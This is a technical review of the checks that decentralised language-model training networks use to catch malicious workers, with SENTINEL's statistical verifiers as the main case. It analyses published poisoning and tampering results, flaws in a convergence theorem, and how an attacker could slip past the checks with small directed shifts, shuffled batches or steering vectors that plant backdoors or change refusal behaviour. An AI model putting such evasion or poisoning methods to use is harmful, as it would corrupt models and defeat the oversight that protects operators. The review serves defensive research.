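But one worker can frame another without any cooperation. Suppose an attacker in stage 4 corrupts only the samples that come from a particular worker in stage 3. These make up a fifth of each worker's samples, so both workers have an average loss of 4.59, and a checker can't tell from the losses which one is guilty. The attacker needs to know who sent each message, which is easy if workers send activations directly to each other, as they now do in Agora.

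IOTA launched without CLASP. In the version that Quinque and colleagues describe, validators instead repeat part of a randomly chosen worker's training and compare the results. Macrocosmos' *Scoring, Rewards & Kicking*, the network's documentation, describes several statistical checks on activations and does not mention CLASP. These checks, which don't score gradients, test whether a worker's output is consistent over time, agrees with that of other workers in the same layer and has the expected structure, and whether it shows signs of shortcuts.

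The network has its own safeguards for honest workers. It adds up scores over about a day, exempts new machines while they download the weights, and restarts machines that crash instead of removing them. It also skips a round of removals that would leave a layer with too few workers. Each training run has a removal policy, which can be to remove every worker below a fixed score, to remove nobody, or to remove a set number of the lowest-scoring workers in each round. The last policy would remove honest workers even from a layer with no attackers, because it applies however good their scores are.

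## How well do the checks work against published attacks?

Nearly all the published evidence on statistical checks between pipeline stages comes from tests of SENTINEL. Dolatabadi and colleagues tried each of twelve kinds of tampering on both activations and gradients. The verifiers caught every attacker whose tampering would have wrecked training. They were much less reliable at detecting noise added to a correct activation, especially outside the setting in which the team developed the check.

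### The main experiment

The main test model follows Meta's Llama-3 design and has 0.6 billion weights in sixteen layers. Each layer is its own stage with eight replicas, for 128 workers in total. Dolatabadi and colleagues trained the model for 5,000 steps on each of three web-text datasets. All workers in the first stage and the last two were honest. In each of the other thirteen stages, two of the eight workers were malicious, for a total of 26 attackers. After a warm-up in which every worker behaved honestly, the attackers became active a quarter at a time. The recall figures imply that only 24 of them did so, which fits four groups of six.

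Without a check, 24 attackers are enough to corrupt almost every pipeline. Each pipeline has thirteen stages that an attacker might occupy, so when all 24 are active, it has only about a 3% chance of containing none.

The team simulated the 128 workers on datacentre servers with eight identical GPUs each. The replicas averaged their gradients at every step, so they all kept the same weights. In a network like Agora, where the GPUs differ and the replicas don't average at every step, honest messages would probably vary more, so the checks would raise more false alarms or need wider limits.

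The runs were also short. At 96 passages of 1,024 tokens per step, the model trained on about 0.5 billion tokens, or less than one per weight. Pluralis-8B trained on 58 per weight, based on figures from Avraham and colleagues.

### Attacks that replace the message

The table shows results on the C4 dataset. The time to a ban is the average for the attackers that the verifiers caught.

| Attack | F1 | Steps to a ban | Loss with check | Loss without check |
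|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 3.819 | 3.821 |
| **On activations** | | | | |
| All zeros | 100 | 6.5 | 3.809 | 11.761 |
| Random values | 100 | 6.5 | 3.827 | 7.778 |
| Activation from 100 steps earlier | 94.1 | 13.2 | 3.841 | 7.675 |
| "Invisible noise" (99%) | 100 | 6.5 | 3.826 | 7.682 |
| All signs reversed | 100 | 6.4 | 3.824 | 4.109 |
| 1% of signs flipped | 100 | 6.3 | 3.825 | 4.670 |
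| Noise added | 88.0 | 14.6 | 3.830 | 3.892 |
| **On gradients** | | | | |
| All zeros | 100 | 6.4 | 3.829 | 3.942 |
| Random values | 100 | 1.0 | 3.818 | 9.595 |
| "Invisible noise" (99%) | 88.4 | 211 | 3.943 | 4.176 |

Without the check, sending zeros led to a loss of 11.76, which is what a model scores if it gives all 128,256 entries in Llama-3's vocabulary the same probability, so the model's predictions were useless. Several other attacks ended with losses between 7.6 and 7.8, probably close to the score of a model that predicts words only from how common they are. Random values and old activations would have this effect because they contain no information about the current text.

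"Invisible noise" belongs in the same group, despite its name. Dolatabadi and colleagues adapted it from a 2019 attack on data-parallel training. The attacker computes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the honest values and sends

$$\hat x = \mu + z\,\sigma\,\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is random noise with standard deviation 1. The 90%, 95% and 99% versions use $z = 1.28$, $1.64$ and $2.33$. The formula discards everything the worker has computed about the particular text and replaces it with noise that is stronger than the variation in a real message. In the toy model used earlier to compare the deviation scores, the 99% version more than doubles the mean absolute difference, and even the 90% version raises it by over a quarter. The verifiers' F1 of 100 therefore says little about whether they would notice a small change.

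A gradient of zeros does little harm, because the earlier stages just learn nothing from that batch. Random gradients with a standard deviation of 1 are disastrous, because honest gradients are orders of magnitude smaller than activations. The verifiers spotted the random gradients very easily and banned the senders after a single step.

Most other bans took about six and a half steps, although five violations are enough for a ban. The delay probably comes from tainted batches, which shield attackers further along the pipeline from blame. If six attackers start together in eight pipelines, each has on average 0.3 others ahead of it in its own pipeline. Each of those shields it for five steps before being banned, which gives an expected 6.5 steps. For a larger grid with sixteen pipelines, the same calculation gives 7.7 steps, and the measured average was 8.0. The shielding does little damage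 because the verifiers discard the gradients of tainted batches.

Some of the results depend on chance. When attackers flipped 10% of the signs in their activations, the verifiers banned no honest workers on C4 or OpenWebText but banned 23 on FineWeb. Dolatabadi and colleagues ran nearly every experiment only once. When they repeated the attack that uses old activations with five random seeds, the F1 averaged 99.6 with a standard deviation of 0.8. The single run in the table scored 94.1, lower than all five repeats.

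### Noise added to a correct message

An attacker that adds noise leaves the honest content in place and sends

$$\hat x = x + \epsilon.$$

Dolatabadi and colleagues call this attack "bias addition", though in the standard version the noise averages zero. It is the most informative of the activation attacks because only it tests whether the check detects a modest disturbance in an otherwise useful message.

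| Setting | Attackers caught | F1 | Loss | Comparison loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B model, 128 workers | 22 of 24 | 88.0 | 3.830 | 3.819 |
| 0.6B model, 256 workers | 20 of 78 | 40.8 | 3.981 | 3.898 |
| 1.2B model, 64 workers | 0 of 15 | 0 | 3.738 | 3.723 |
| 0.6B model, messages compressed 25-fold | none | 0 | 4.325 | 4.249 |

The comparison losses in the first and third rows come from runs without attackers. The results for the other two settings don't include such a run, so the table uses runs in which the verifiers caught every attacker. The first three rows are for the C4 dataset, and the last is for FineWeb-EDU, a selection of educational web pages. In the first row, 25% of the workers in each attacked stage were malicious, and in the others 37.5% were.

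The check worked fairly well in the main setting, though it also banned four honest workers. It failed on the larger grid, probably in part because the minimum limits there were wider (25% of the median instead of 15%). Noise that raised a score by 20% could therefore lead to a ban on the small grid but never on the large one.

Under compression, the verifiers missed all the random noise but caught 75% of the workers that added a constant to their activations, which shifts every value in the same direction.

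The strength of the noise may also have differed between settings, which makes the rows hard to compare. For example, gradient noise on the 0.6-billion-parameter model raised the loss to 10.8 without checks, and with them the verifiers banned the senders after one step. On the 1.2-billion-parameter model, the verifiers caught nobody, yet the loss was only 3.805. The noise must have been much weaker there, or that run would have collapsed too.

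### Mixed attacks and larger models

Dolatabadi and colleagues made three of the eight workers in each attacked stage malicious and gave each a randomly chosen attack, because real attackers would not all use the same method. In the first three rows of the table, the mixture included attacks on both activations and gradients. The last three rows cover only activation attacks and use the FineWeb or FineWeb-EDU dataset.

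| Model | Precision | Recall | Loss with attacks | Loss without attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 0.6B, C4 | 83.7% | 92.3% | 3.831 | 3.821 |
| Llama-3, 0.6B, FineWeb | 81.8% | 92.3% | 3.827 | 3.840 |
| Llama-3, 0.6B, OpenWebText | 91.9% | 87.2% | 3.784 | 3.778 |
| Llama-4, 0.4B | 73.5% | 92.3% | 3.617 | 3.628 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 1B | 94.6% | 97.2% | 3.421 | 3.393 |
| Llama-3, 4B | 94.9% | 68.6% | 3.714 | 3.668 |

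Two clean runs on FineWeb, one with the check and one without, ended 0.022 apart, so differences of 0.02 or less mean little here. By that standard, the check fully protected the 0.6-billion-parameter model. On C4, it caught 36 of 39 attackers but also banned seven honest workers.

The small Llama-4 and DeepSeek-V3 models are mixture-of-experts designs, in which each token passes through only some of the weights in a layer. The verifiers caught nearly all the attackers without new settings, but they also banned 13 honest workers on the Llama-4 model.

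The result for the 4-billion-parameter model is weaker. The verifiers missed almost a third of the attackers, and the loss was 0.046 higher than in the clean run. Dolatabadi and colleagues describe this as "without major performance degradation". This mixture contained no attacks on gradients, so they can't explain the low recall.

The most worrying result for honest participants was on the 1.2-billion-parameter model. When attackers sent activations from 100 steps earlier, the verifiers caught all 15 attackers, but with a precision of only 37.5%. That implies 40 accused workers, which is the total number in the five stages open to attackers, so the verifiers apparently accused everyone there. The loss still ended at 3.774, only 0.051 above the clean run, so anyone who looked only at the loss would have missed the false accusations. Dolatabadi and colleagues acknowledge that they need to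 reduce false positives in this case.

The paper also reports runs of 30,000 steps on two models. Half of the workers in each attacked stage were malicious, but only one attacker started at a time. The 0.6-billion-parameter model finished within 0.01 of its clean loss on all three datasets. A smaller model based on GPT-2 finished above its own clean loss by 0.097 on C4, 0.040 on OpenWebText and 0.021 on FineWeb. The C4 result is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that both models' losses closely track the clean runs.

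Defences for data parallelism can run alongside the check. Under mixed attacks, the loss on FineWeb was 3.827 with ordinary gradient averaging, 3.873 with Krum and 3.883 with a related rule called Bulyan. The extra protection may raise the loss slightly, although the attackers' timing was not identical across these runs.

### A run on separate machines

The SWARM experiment is the closest to real use. Dolatabadi and colleagues rented 128 separate cloud machines for the workers, compressed the messages 25-fold and trained for 2,500 steps. Three of the eight workers in each attacked stage were malicious. The attacks disrupted training without the check, but training continued in both runs that used it. The verifiers caught 75% of the attackers in the run where all of them tampered with gradients, and 66.7% in the run that also included attacks on activations.

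Dolatabadi and colleagues attribute the low recall to weak attacks that don't disrupt training. Another part of the explanation may be that the mixture of gradient attacks included scaling, since in the main experiment the verifiers never caught workers that scaled their gradients by −1. If roughly a fifth of the attackers used that method, they would account for most of the quarter that went undetected. The paper shows the outcome as loss curves, which are good evidence that training didn't collapse, but differences of a few hundredths in loss are hard to read from them.

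The hardware in this run was also less varied than in a volunteer network. All the workers for the intermediate layers used Nvidia T4 GPUs, so it is unclear how many honest workers the check would ban if some had consumer cards and others had datacentre ones.

### Does what escapes do little harm?

Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that the missed attacks hardly matter. Their main evidence is a plot of F1 against validation loss for "more than 75" attack setups. The three results tables behind it list 72 attacks (the same 24 on each of three datasets, all with one model) and three clean runs. The plot therefore leaves out the larger grid, the larger models, compression and SWARM, where the verifiers missed the most attackers.

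The claim holds up well for destructive attacks, which should reassure an operator who mainly fears a collapsed run. In 33 of the 72 setups, the loss without the check ended above 7, and the verifiers caught every attacker in these setups. In the other 39, the loss without the check stayed below 5, so training still worked to some extent.

It holds up less well if "little harm" means that the model is about as good as it would have been without the attack. The longer runs provide a rough scale for the damage. Training the 0.6-billion-parameter model six times as long lowered its clean loss on C4 from 3.821 to 3.347, or about 0.18 for each doubling. The noise that the checks missed raised the loss by 0.083 on the 256-worker grid and by 0.076 under compression. Either increase is equivalent to losing up to a quarter of the training. Loss falls faster early in training, so the true figure is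 probably somewhat lower, but it would still be a large expense for a network that pays for its computing power. On the 1.2-billion-parameter model, by contrast, the missed activation noise raised the loss by only 0.015, which could be chance.

Attackers can also do harm before the verifiers catch them. In training on C4, workers that added "invisible noise" to their gradients lasted between 100 and 230 steps on average, and about a fifth to a quarter of them were never banned. The final loss was 0.12 to 0.15 above that of the clean run, compared with about 0.36 above it without the check, so the check prevented more than half of the damage. The undetected gradient sign flips discussed earlier caused similar harm.

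The paper also offers a theorem, which says that undetected tampering can shift the final result only by an amount proportional to the threshold. The proof has a gap. Let $\varepsilon$ be the size of the change a worker makes, $\gamma$ the share of malicious workers and $L$ the fastest rate at which a deviation score can respond to a change. The proof shows that the score rises by at most

$$L(1+\gamma)\,\varepsilon.$$

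If this is below the threshold $\tau$, the change always escapes detection. Dolatabadi and colleagues then use the inequality in the other direction and conclude that a change can escape only if

$$\varepsilon \le \frac{\tau}{L(1+\gamma)}.$$

That doesn't follow, because a score can change much more slowly than its maximum rate. For example, reversing a gradient changes it by twice its length but barely changes any of the four scores. The theorem therefore bounds the harm from small changes, but not from large changes that go undetected.

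### Replication and use

As of December 2026, no other group seems to have repeated these experiments, which matters more than usual because the results depend on tuned thresholds. Dolatabadi and colleagues say that more tuning might improve the results, and they warn that the method may not generalise to every attack strategy. They also tested one attacker that knows how the check works, which a later section discusses.

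The main alternative with published results is duplicated computation, which Lu and colleagues proposed. In the mixed attacks on OpenWebText, SENTINEL caught 34 of the 39 attackers and wrongly banned three honest workers. Duplicated computation should catch all 39, but at half the speed.

Pluralis, where Dolatabadi and colleagues work, has not yet deployed the check in its public network. In the Pluralis-8B run, each worker instead monitored its own log and shut itself down if its gradients contained invalid values or if it failed two of its last three rounds of weight averaging. Avraham and colleagues designed this rule for unreliable machines. It works well for them because the operator needs no access to a contributor's computer. A malicious contributor who managed to run modified software could remove the rule.

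## How much room is left inside normal statistics?

Most of the published attacks replaced a message or changed it at random. A worker that chooses its changes carefully has far more options, because a verifier measures very little of what a message contains. In the main test model, the activation for one passage has 1,024 coordinates for each of 1,024 tokens, or about a million numbers. Each worker handled twelve passages per step, and SENTINEL's verifier reduces all twelve activations to four scores.

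### Four limits on a million numbers

If an honest message has all four scores comfortably inside their limits, the worker can change it in any direction and still pass, as long as the change is small enough. Tighter limits shrink the allowed region but don't rule out any direction.

The checks leave much more room in some directions than in others. For small changes, a smooth score responds only to the part of the change that lies along one direction, so four such scores respond to at most four directions out of a million. To push the message a certain way without moving the scores, a worker can remove the parts of the push that lie along those four directions. If the push is unrelated to the scores, this typically reduces its squared length by about four millionths.

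Larger changes do affect the scores, and the earlier toy model gives an idea of how large a change can be and still pass. Suppose the worker adds the same vector to every token, with 0.55 in half of the coordinates and −0.55 in the rest. The mean absolute difference rises by just under 15%, and the other three scores rise by less. These increases are all within SENTINEL's minimum limits for the main test model, so the message passes. The added vector is more than half as long as the text part of a typical token.

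### What the best possible test could detect

Statistics also sets a limit on what any test can achieve, however many scores it uses. Suppose honest tokens are independent and normally distributed with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and the worker adds the vector $\delta$ to each of them. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much evidence one token gives, on average, that the message is shifted:

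$$\mathrm{KL} = \tfrac12\,\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta.$$

The evidence from independent tokens adds up. With $N$ tokens, the best test separates shifted messages from honest ones by

$$z = \sqrt{2N\cdot\mathrm{KL}} = \sqrt{N\,\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta}$$

standard deviations. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, no other test with the same false positive rate catches more. If $z$ is 1 and the verifier accepts a false positive rate of 1%, even the best test catches only 9% of the shifted messages. The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ means that a shift is harder to detect where honest tokens vary more. If their variance is 100 times larger along one direction, the worker can shift the message ten times as far along it for the same risk.

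In the simplest case, the variance is the same in all directions. If the worker shifts its 12,288 tokens by 0.05 standard deviations, $z$ measured along the direction of the shift is $0.05\times\sqrt{12{,}288}\approx 5.5$. A test on $z$ with a false positive rate of 0.01% catches about 97% of the shifted messages.

But the verifier doesn't know the direction. A typical random direction among 1,024 picks up only 1/32 of the shift, which lowers $z$ to about 0.17. The test then catches 0.02% of the shifted messages, hardly more than the share of honest ones it flags. A verifier could instead test the sum of the squared deviations across all coordinates. For honest messages this sum averages 1,024 with a standard deviation of about 45, and the shift adds only 31.

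Patience helps a great deal here. The table also shows what happens if the verifier averages one worker's messages over ten steps.

| Where the test measures | $z$ for one message | $z$ over ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Along the direction of the shift | 5.5 | 17.5 |
| All 1,024 coordinates together | 0.7 | 6.8 |
| Along a random direction | 0.17 | 0.55 |

In this ideal case, a constant shift becomes obvious within ten steps even if the verifier doesn't know where to look. To detect it, the verifier needs a separate average for each worker, but SENTINEL's reference average pools all the workers in a stage. The shift that passed SENTINEL's four scores in the toy model was 17.6 standard deviations long, about 350 times the shift in this example.

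Real activations are harder to test than the formula implies, because the tokens in a passage aren't independent. If every pair of tokens in a passage has a correlation of 0.01 along the tested direction, the variance of their average is eleven times what it would be for independent tokens, and $z$ falls from 5.5 to 1.7. Averaging over more passages reduces this problem.

Collecting more tokens doesn't help as much with drift. Honest messages move away from the reference as the weights change, and replicas differ from each other if they average their weights only occasionally. If these honest differences are typically 0.05 standard deviations, a shift of the same size never gets above $z=1$, however many tokens the verifier collects.

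The worker also doesn't have to shift every token. If it moves twelve of its 12,288 tokens by five standard deviations, the average moves by 0.005 standard deviations, and even a test of the average along the right direction gives a $z$ of about 0.5.

Some harmful changes leave no statistical trace in the message. Suppose a worker processes its twelve passages correctly but sends the results in a different order. The last stage would then score the predictions for one passage against the words of another. If honest batches contain random passages in random order, the shuffled message has exactly the same distribution as an honest one, so no test that uses only this message and earlier ones can catch the worker more often than it flags honest workers.

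The resulting errors would probably make the returning gradients look unusual, but the verifier would flag whoever sent those gradients. A verifier could catch the shuffling by comparing each passage's output with its input. The two should be similar because every layer adds to a running total. SENTINEL's scores don't include that comparison.

### What SENTINEL's theorem says

The convergence theorem by Dolatabadi and colleagues is meant to show that whatever room remains can do only limited harm. The argument has four steps:

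1. If a share $\gamma$ of a stage's workers are malicious and none of them changes its message by more than $\varepsilon$, the reference average moves by at most $\gamma\varepsilon$.
2. With a detection threshold of $\tau$, a worker escapes only if $\varepsilon \le \tau/(L(1+\gamma))$, where $L$ is a score's fastest rate of response.
3. Later stages amplify the change. The weight gradient of the attacked stage, averaged over its replicas, is off by at most
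$$\zeta = \gamma\, G\,\frac{\tau}{L(1+\gamma)},$$
where $G$ is the product of the sensitivities of the attacked stage and all later ones.
4. Training therefore ends up near a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. After $T$ steps,
$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta_t)\rVert^2 \le \frac{\mathcal{L}_0-\mathcal{L}^*}{\alpha T}+\frac{A\zeta^2+B\sigma^2}{\alpha}.$$

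Here $\mathcal{L}_0$ is the initial loss, $\mathcal{L}^*$ is a lower bound on the loss, $\sigma^2$ is the ordinary noise in the gradients, and $\alpha$, $A$ and $B$ depend on the learning rate and the momentum. The first term shrinks during training, but the second remains, and the tampering affects it through $\zeta^2$.

The first step is sound, but each of the others has a problem.

**The undetected change.** As noted earlier, the second step applies an inequality in the wrong direction. This can cause a serious error with the sign flip ratio. The ratio ignores magnitudes, so even a tiny change can flip a sign. Its rate of response therefore has no upper limit, and $L$ is infinite. The formula would then give zero as the largest undetected change, although a worker can change a message greatly without flipping any signs.

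A correct proof would need to show that every change of a given size moves at least one score by some minimum amount. This is impossible with four scores, because any continuous formula that turns a million numbers into four gives some different messages identical scores.

The mean absolute difference does limit how far an accepted message can be from the honest one. In the toy model, the honest message differs from the reference by an average of 0.80 per entry, and an accepted message can differ from the reference by at most 0.92, so the two messages can differ by at most 1.72 per entry on average. But the honest message's entries average only 0.89 in size, so the bound allows a change almost twice as large as the message.

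**Amplification.** An attacker in stage 2 of 16 has fourteen stages after it. If each can enlarge a change by a factor of 1.5, the total factor is $1.5^{14}\approx 292$, and squaring it in the last step gives about 85,000. With a factor of 1.1 per stage, the total is 3.8. Dolatabadi and colleagues say their bounds are not the tightest possible, and they don't estimate the constants, so we can't use the theorem to calculate how much harm a given threshold allows.

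The proof also uses the wrong kind of sensitivity. It multiplies first derivatives, which describe how much later activations change when an earlier one does. How much the *gradient* changes depends on second derivatives, which describe curvature. Suppose the message is a single number $h$ and the later stages turn it into the loss $\sin(100h)/100$. The slope of this loss is $\cos(100h)$, which is always between −1 and 1, so by the proof's reasoning, moving $h$ from 0 to 0.0314 should change the gradient by at most 0.0314. The gradient actually goes from 1 to about −1.

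An extra assumption that limits the curvature could repair this. The proof bounds the error only in the attacked stage's own weights, so it would also have to cover the other stages, which the tampering affects too.

The last step of the convergence proof works only if $\alpha$ is positive and another coefficient is negative. Both coefficients depend on a constant that can be chosen freely. With momentum of 0.9, a common setting, the first condition requires this constant to be above 2.25 and the second requires it to be below 1.06, so no value satisfies both. The conditions are compatible only if momentum is below about 0.45.

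A different proof could probably avoid this, since the method is known to converge at higher momentum. But the experiments used a different optimiser, AdamW, which divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradient. Weights with tiny gradients can therefore move quickly, so a small but consistent bias in those gradients may matter more than the theorem implies.

### What a small gradient leaves open

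Even a corrected version of the theorem would show only that the gradient becomes small on average. That means small adjustments to the weights would barely change the loss on the training text. If a backdoor's trigger never appears in that text, the loss doesn't depend on how the model responds to the trigger, so a model with a backdoor and one without can both have a gradient of zero.

*The poison of dimensionality* (2024) proves a related result for linear and logistic regression trained with a clipped mean or the geometric median, two rules that limit how far a minority can move the combined gradient. Under either rule, attackers can still make almost any model they choose a stationary point of training if there are enough weights. The theorem requires at least $169H^2/P^2$ weights, where $H$ and $P$ are the numbers of honest and poisoned examples. With one poisoned example for every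 ten honest ones, that is 16,900 weights, far fewer than language models have.

In one version for linear regression, the attackers draw their inputs from the same distribution as the honest inputs and change only the labels, so testing the inputs wouldn't reveal the attack. The result doesn't apply directly to SENTINEL, whose theorem concerns the gradient of the honest loss. But it shows that limiting how far attackers can move each gradient doesn't necessarily limit which model they end up with.

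### Older results on averaged gradients

*The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) had already reached similar conclusions for data-parallel training. It showed that an attacker's leeway grows with the number of weights, $d$. Rules such as Krum compare whole gradients by distance. If honest values of each weight's gradient vary by about $\sigma$, honest gradients lie roughly $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ from their average. An attacker can stay within that distance while changing the gradient of only one weight. With a million weights, it can shift that weight's gradient by about $1{,}000\sigma$.

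El Mhamdi and colleagues concluded that "convergence is not enough", because training can converge to a useless model. They proposed Bulyan, which also trims extreme values for each weight separately, and proved that it shrinks the leeway to the order of $1/\sqrt{d}$.

A year later, *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) got past Bulyan by changing every weight a little. Suppose 24 of 50 workers are malicious. To control the median, they need two honest workers whose values are more extreme than theirs. In a normal distribution, 4% of values, or two in 50, lie more than 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, so the attackers all submit the mean plus 1.75 standard deviations. This is slightly optimistic, because only 26 workers are honest, and counting only those gives about 1.4 standard deviations.

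Baruch and colleagues used smaller shifts in their experiments. On the image dataset CIFAR-10, a fifth of the workers shifted every weight by one standard deviation. The model lost 66% of its accuracy with Krum, 52% with Bulyan and 45% with a trimmed mean. With plain averaging it lost 28%, because the honest majority diluted the shift. Baruch's team also planted backdoors with shifts of 0.2 standard deviations.

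Baruch and colleagues' attack worked because it shifted all the malicious values in the same direction. SENTINEL's "invisible noise" version uses random noise instead, which largely cancels out over many tokens and steps.

### Why small biases add up

*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) explained why consistent biases are so effective. Suppose 10 of 50 workers shift their gradient for one weight by half a standard deviation. The average moves by 0.1 standard deviations, which is less than its ordinary noise of 0.14 per step. Over 100 steps, the shifts add up to 10, while the noise partly cancels and adds up to only 1.4.

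They proved that no rule that ignores history can overcome this. On some problems, the final loss stays above the optimum by an amount of order

$$\frac{\delta\sigma^2}{\mu},$$

where $\delta$ is now the share of malicious workers, $\sigma^2$ the variance of honest gradients and $\mu$ the curvature of the loss. The median, Krum and Bulyan all have this limit.

Karimireddy and colleagues use worker momentum, in which each worker submits a running average of its own gradients. With a decay rate of 0.9, averaging shrinks the honest noise to 23% of its original size but leaves a constant shift unchanged. A shift of half a standard deviation therefore becomes 2.2 standard deviations of the averaged noise, or 7 with a decay rate of 0.99. They proved that training then converges if the server uses a suitable robust rule to combine these averages.

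This works only if the malicious workers stay the same. If a different group can be malicious in each round, the lower bound applies to every method. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering participants in advance, which is difficult in a network meant to be open to strangers.

*Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) demonstrates the problem in a small simulation with three workers and 3,000 rounds. The malicious role passes from one worker to another, and each worker's running average still contains the bias after the worker behaves honestly again. As a result, training with worker momentum drifts towards worse solutions, whether the server uses the mean or the median.

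High dimensionality is also still a difficulty. *On the Byzantine Fault Tolerance of signSGD with Majority Vote* (2025) studies a rule in which workers vote on whether each weight should go up or down. The paper works out how many malicious workers the rule can tolerate, but lists very large models and differing data sources as limitations.

### What carries over to pipelines

The accumulation argument also applies here, because an altered activation changes the weight gradients that honest workers in other stages compute from it. A consistent change to activations therefore produces a consistent bias in the weights.

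A separate running average of each worker's activations is analogous to worker momentum, and it is what made the ten-step test so much stronger. Adding it to SENTINEL would take little memory, since averaging over all tokens leaves only 1,024 numbers to store per worker and stage boundary. It would catch a constant shift, but not a shuffled batch or a change that affects only a few tokens.

Robust averaging carries over less well, because it assumes that most replicas submit unbiased gradients. In SWARM, an attacker that handles an eighth of the batches in its stage also supplies about an eighth of the input to every worker in the next stage. Even if those workers are honest, their weight gradients all have roughly the same bias, so none stands out and taking the median doesn't remove the bias.

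## Can an attacker who knows the check still steer training?

An attacker who knows the check can probably still steer training, but nobody has shown this against a working check. In the only published test of an attacker that knows SENTINEL's method, the verifiers caught every attacker, but the attack was weak. In a separate study with no verifier, a worker in a single middle stage planted a backdoor by changing its own weights, so it never had to falsify a message.

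### An attacker that copies the average

Dolatabadi and colleagues tested the informed attacker on their main model, with two malicious workers among the eight in each attacked stage. Each attacker keeps a running average of its own messages, using the same decay rate as the verifier. It then replaces its real results with a copy of this average from 22 steps earlier for activations, or 11 for gradients, and adds a push towards a fixed target and some random noise. The average is supposed to make the messages look normal while the push moves training in a constant direction.

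| Target of the attack | F1 | Loss with check | Loss without check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 100 | 3.835 | 7.776 |
| Gradients | 100 | 3.818 | 7.777 |

The loss without an attack was 3.819, so the check prevented nearly all the damage. Dolatabadi and colleagues explain that the attackers supply only a minority of the messages in the verifier's average, so they can't disrupt training while most workers are honest.

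That may be true, but the attack has a more basic weakness: its messages contain no information about the current text. Without the check, the loss was almost the same as when attackers sent random values (7.778), so the later stages evidently learned nothing useful from these messages.

Messages without content can also be easy to spot, because honest activations lie far from the average. In the earlier toy model, the mean absolute difference from the reference is 0.80 for an honest message but only about 0.19 for an old average of one worker's messages, well below the lower limit of 0.68. Adding noise increases the difference but doesn't restore the missing content.

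The attack also doesn't use the four deviation scores or their limits. A stronger attacker would start from the correct activation and look for the most useful change that keeps all four scores within their limits. The arithmetic in the previous section suggests that such changes exist, but no published experiment seems to have tested this against SENTINEL. Dolatabadi and colleagues measured only detection and loss, so their results wouldn't show whether an undetected attack had moved the model towards the attacker's target.

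### What a constant push does to learning

Some evidence on what a more careful attacker could achieve comes from researchers who shift activations during training to improve a model. In 2025, Chen, Arditi and others introduced persona vectors, directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). To find one, they average the activations from answers that show the trait and subtract the average from answers that don't. Adding the vector to a finished model's activations makes the trait stronger.

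Adding a trait's vector during training can keep the model from learning the trait. In preventative steering, researchers add the vector while they fine-tune the model and remove it afterwards. Suppose fitting the training text requires a value of 3 along the trait's direction, and the model currently produces 1. Ordinary training would change the weights until they produce 3. If the researchers add 2, the total is already 3, so training has no error to correct along that direction. When they remove the vector, the model still produces 1.

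Suppose the training text calls for only 1. The added 2 makes the total too high, so the weights learn to produce −1 to compensate. The model still produces −1 after the researchers remove the vector. Adding a vector during training can therefore change the model even if the training text is harmless.

Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up Experiments on Preventative Steering*, observed both effects in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They first taught the model 1,000 new facts, which raised its accuracy on those facts from about 6% to 93% but also made it hallucinate more. Adding the hallucination vector during training kept hallucination at its original level, and the model still got 79% of the new facts right. They then trained on ordinary medical text that doesn't encourage sycophancy or hallucination. With the vectors added, the scores for both traits fell from normal to about zero. Accuracy on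 MMLU, a test of general knowledge, hardly changed.

Chen and Arditi added vectors at every layer, which a worker with one stage can't do. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, 2026) added them at a single layer, which is closer to what a malicious stage could do. They fine-tuned three models on data that encourages hallucination and measured how often each model complied with harmful requests.

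| Model | Compliance without the vector | Compliance with the vector |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% |

The hallucination vector thus had a large effect on refusals, which it wasn't meant to change. It had less effect on hallucination itself, which stayed at 70% or more. The models' answers remained coherent, and MMLU accuracy varied by at most 2.1 percentage points as Tang and colleagues changed the vector's strength. Someone who monitored only general ability would have missed the change in refusals.

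Here the side effect made the models safer, largely by undoing harm from the training data. But with a sycophancy vector, compliance on Llama rose from 8.2% to 11.9%. Each figure comes from a single run, so this small increase could be due to chance, but the drops in the table are too large to explain that way.

*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) also added a vector at one layer, in nine experiments with models from five families. The training data showed a wanted trait, such as answering in French, and an unwanted one, such as giving dangerous advice. Adding the vector, a method called preventative steering, was one of the better existing ways to teach the first trait without the second, though results varied a lot between experiments. A vector added at one layer can therefore influence what a model learns fairly selectively.

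In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) provide indirect evidence that training picks up weak but consistent signals. They added a vector to one copy of a model, had it generate text and trained a second copy on that text. The second copy's activations shifted in the vector's direction, even when the vector was random. The gradients had only a small component along the vector, which accumulated with Adam, a close relative of the AdamW optimiser in SENTINEL's experiments, but not with plain gradient descent. The effect was weaker and less consistent when they trained all the weights instead of a small add-on. The vector also affected the second copy through the text, not by being added directly to its activations.

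### How large were these pushes?

These studies don't show whether the pushes would pass a check, because they give the strength as a multiple of the trait vector. That vector is the average difference in activations between answers with and without the trait, which could be small or large relative to a normal activation. Tang and colleagues used up to three times the vector, and Riché and colleagues found that five times worked better than one.

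*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) explains why the multiples are hard to compare. The length of activations varies considerably with depth and between model families, so the same addition can be negligible at one layer and overwhelming at another. The paper therefore expresses the strength as a percentage of each activation's length, and tests values from 0 to 100% in steps of 10%. But it steers models that have already been trained, so its results don't show how large an addition must be to change what a model learns.

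SENTINEL's verifiers caught most of the workers that added a constant to compressed activations, but in the toy model, none of the four scores flagged a push more than half as long as a token's text part. To settle the question, an experiment would need to measure both the deviation scores and the change in behaviour in the same run.

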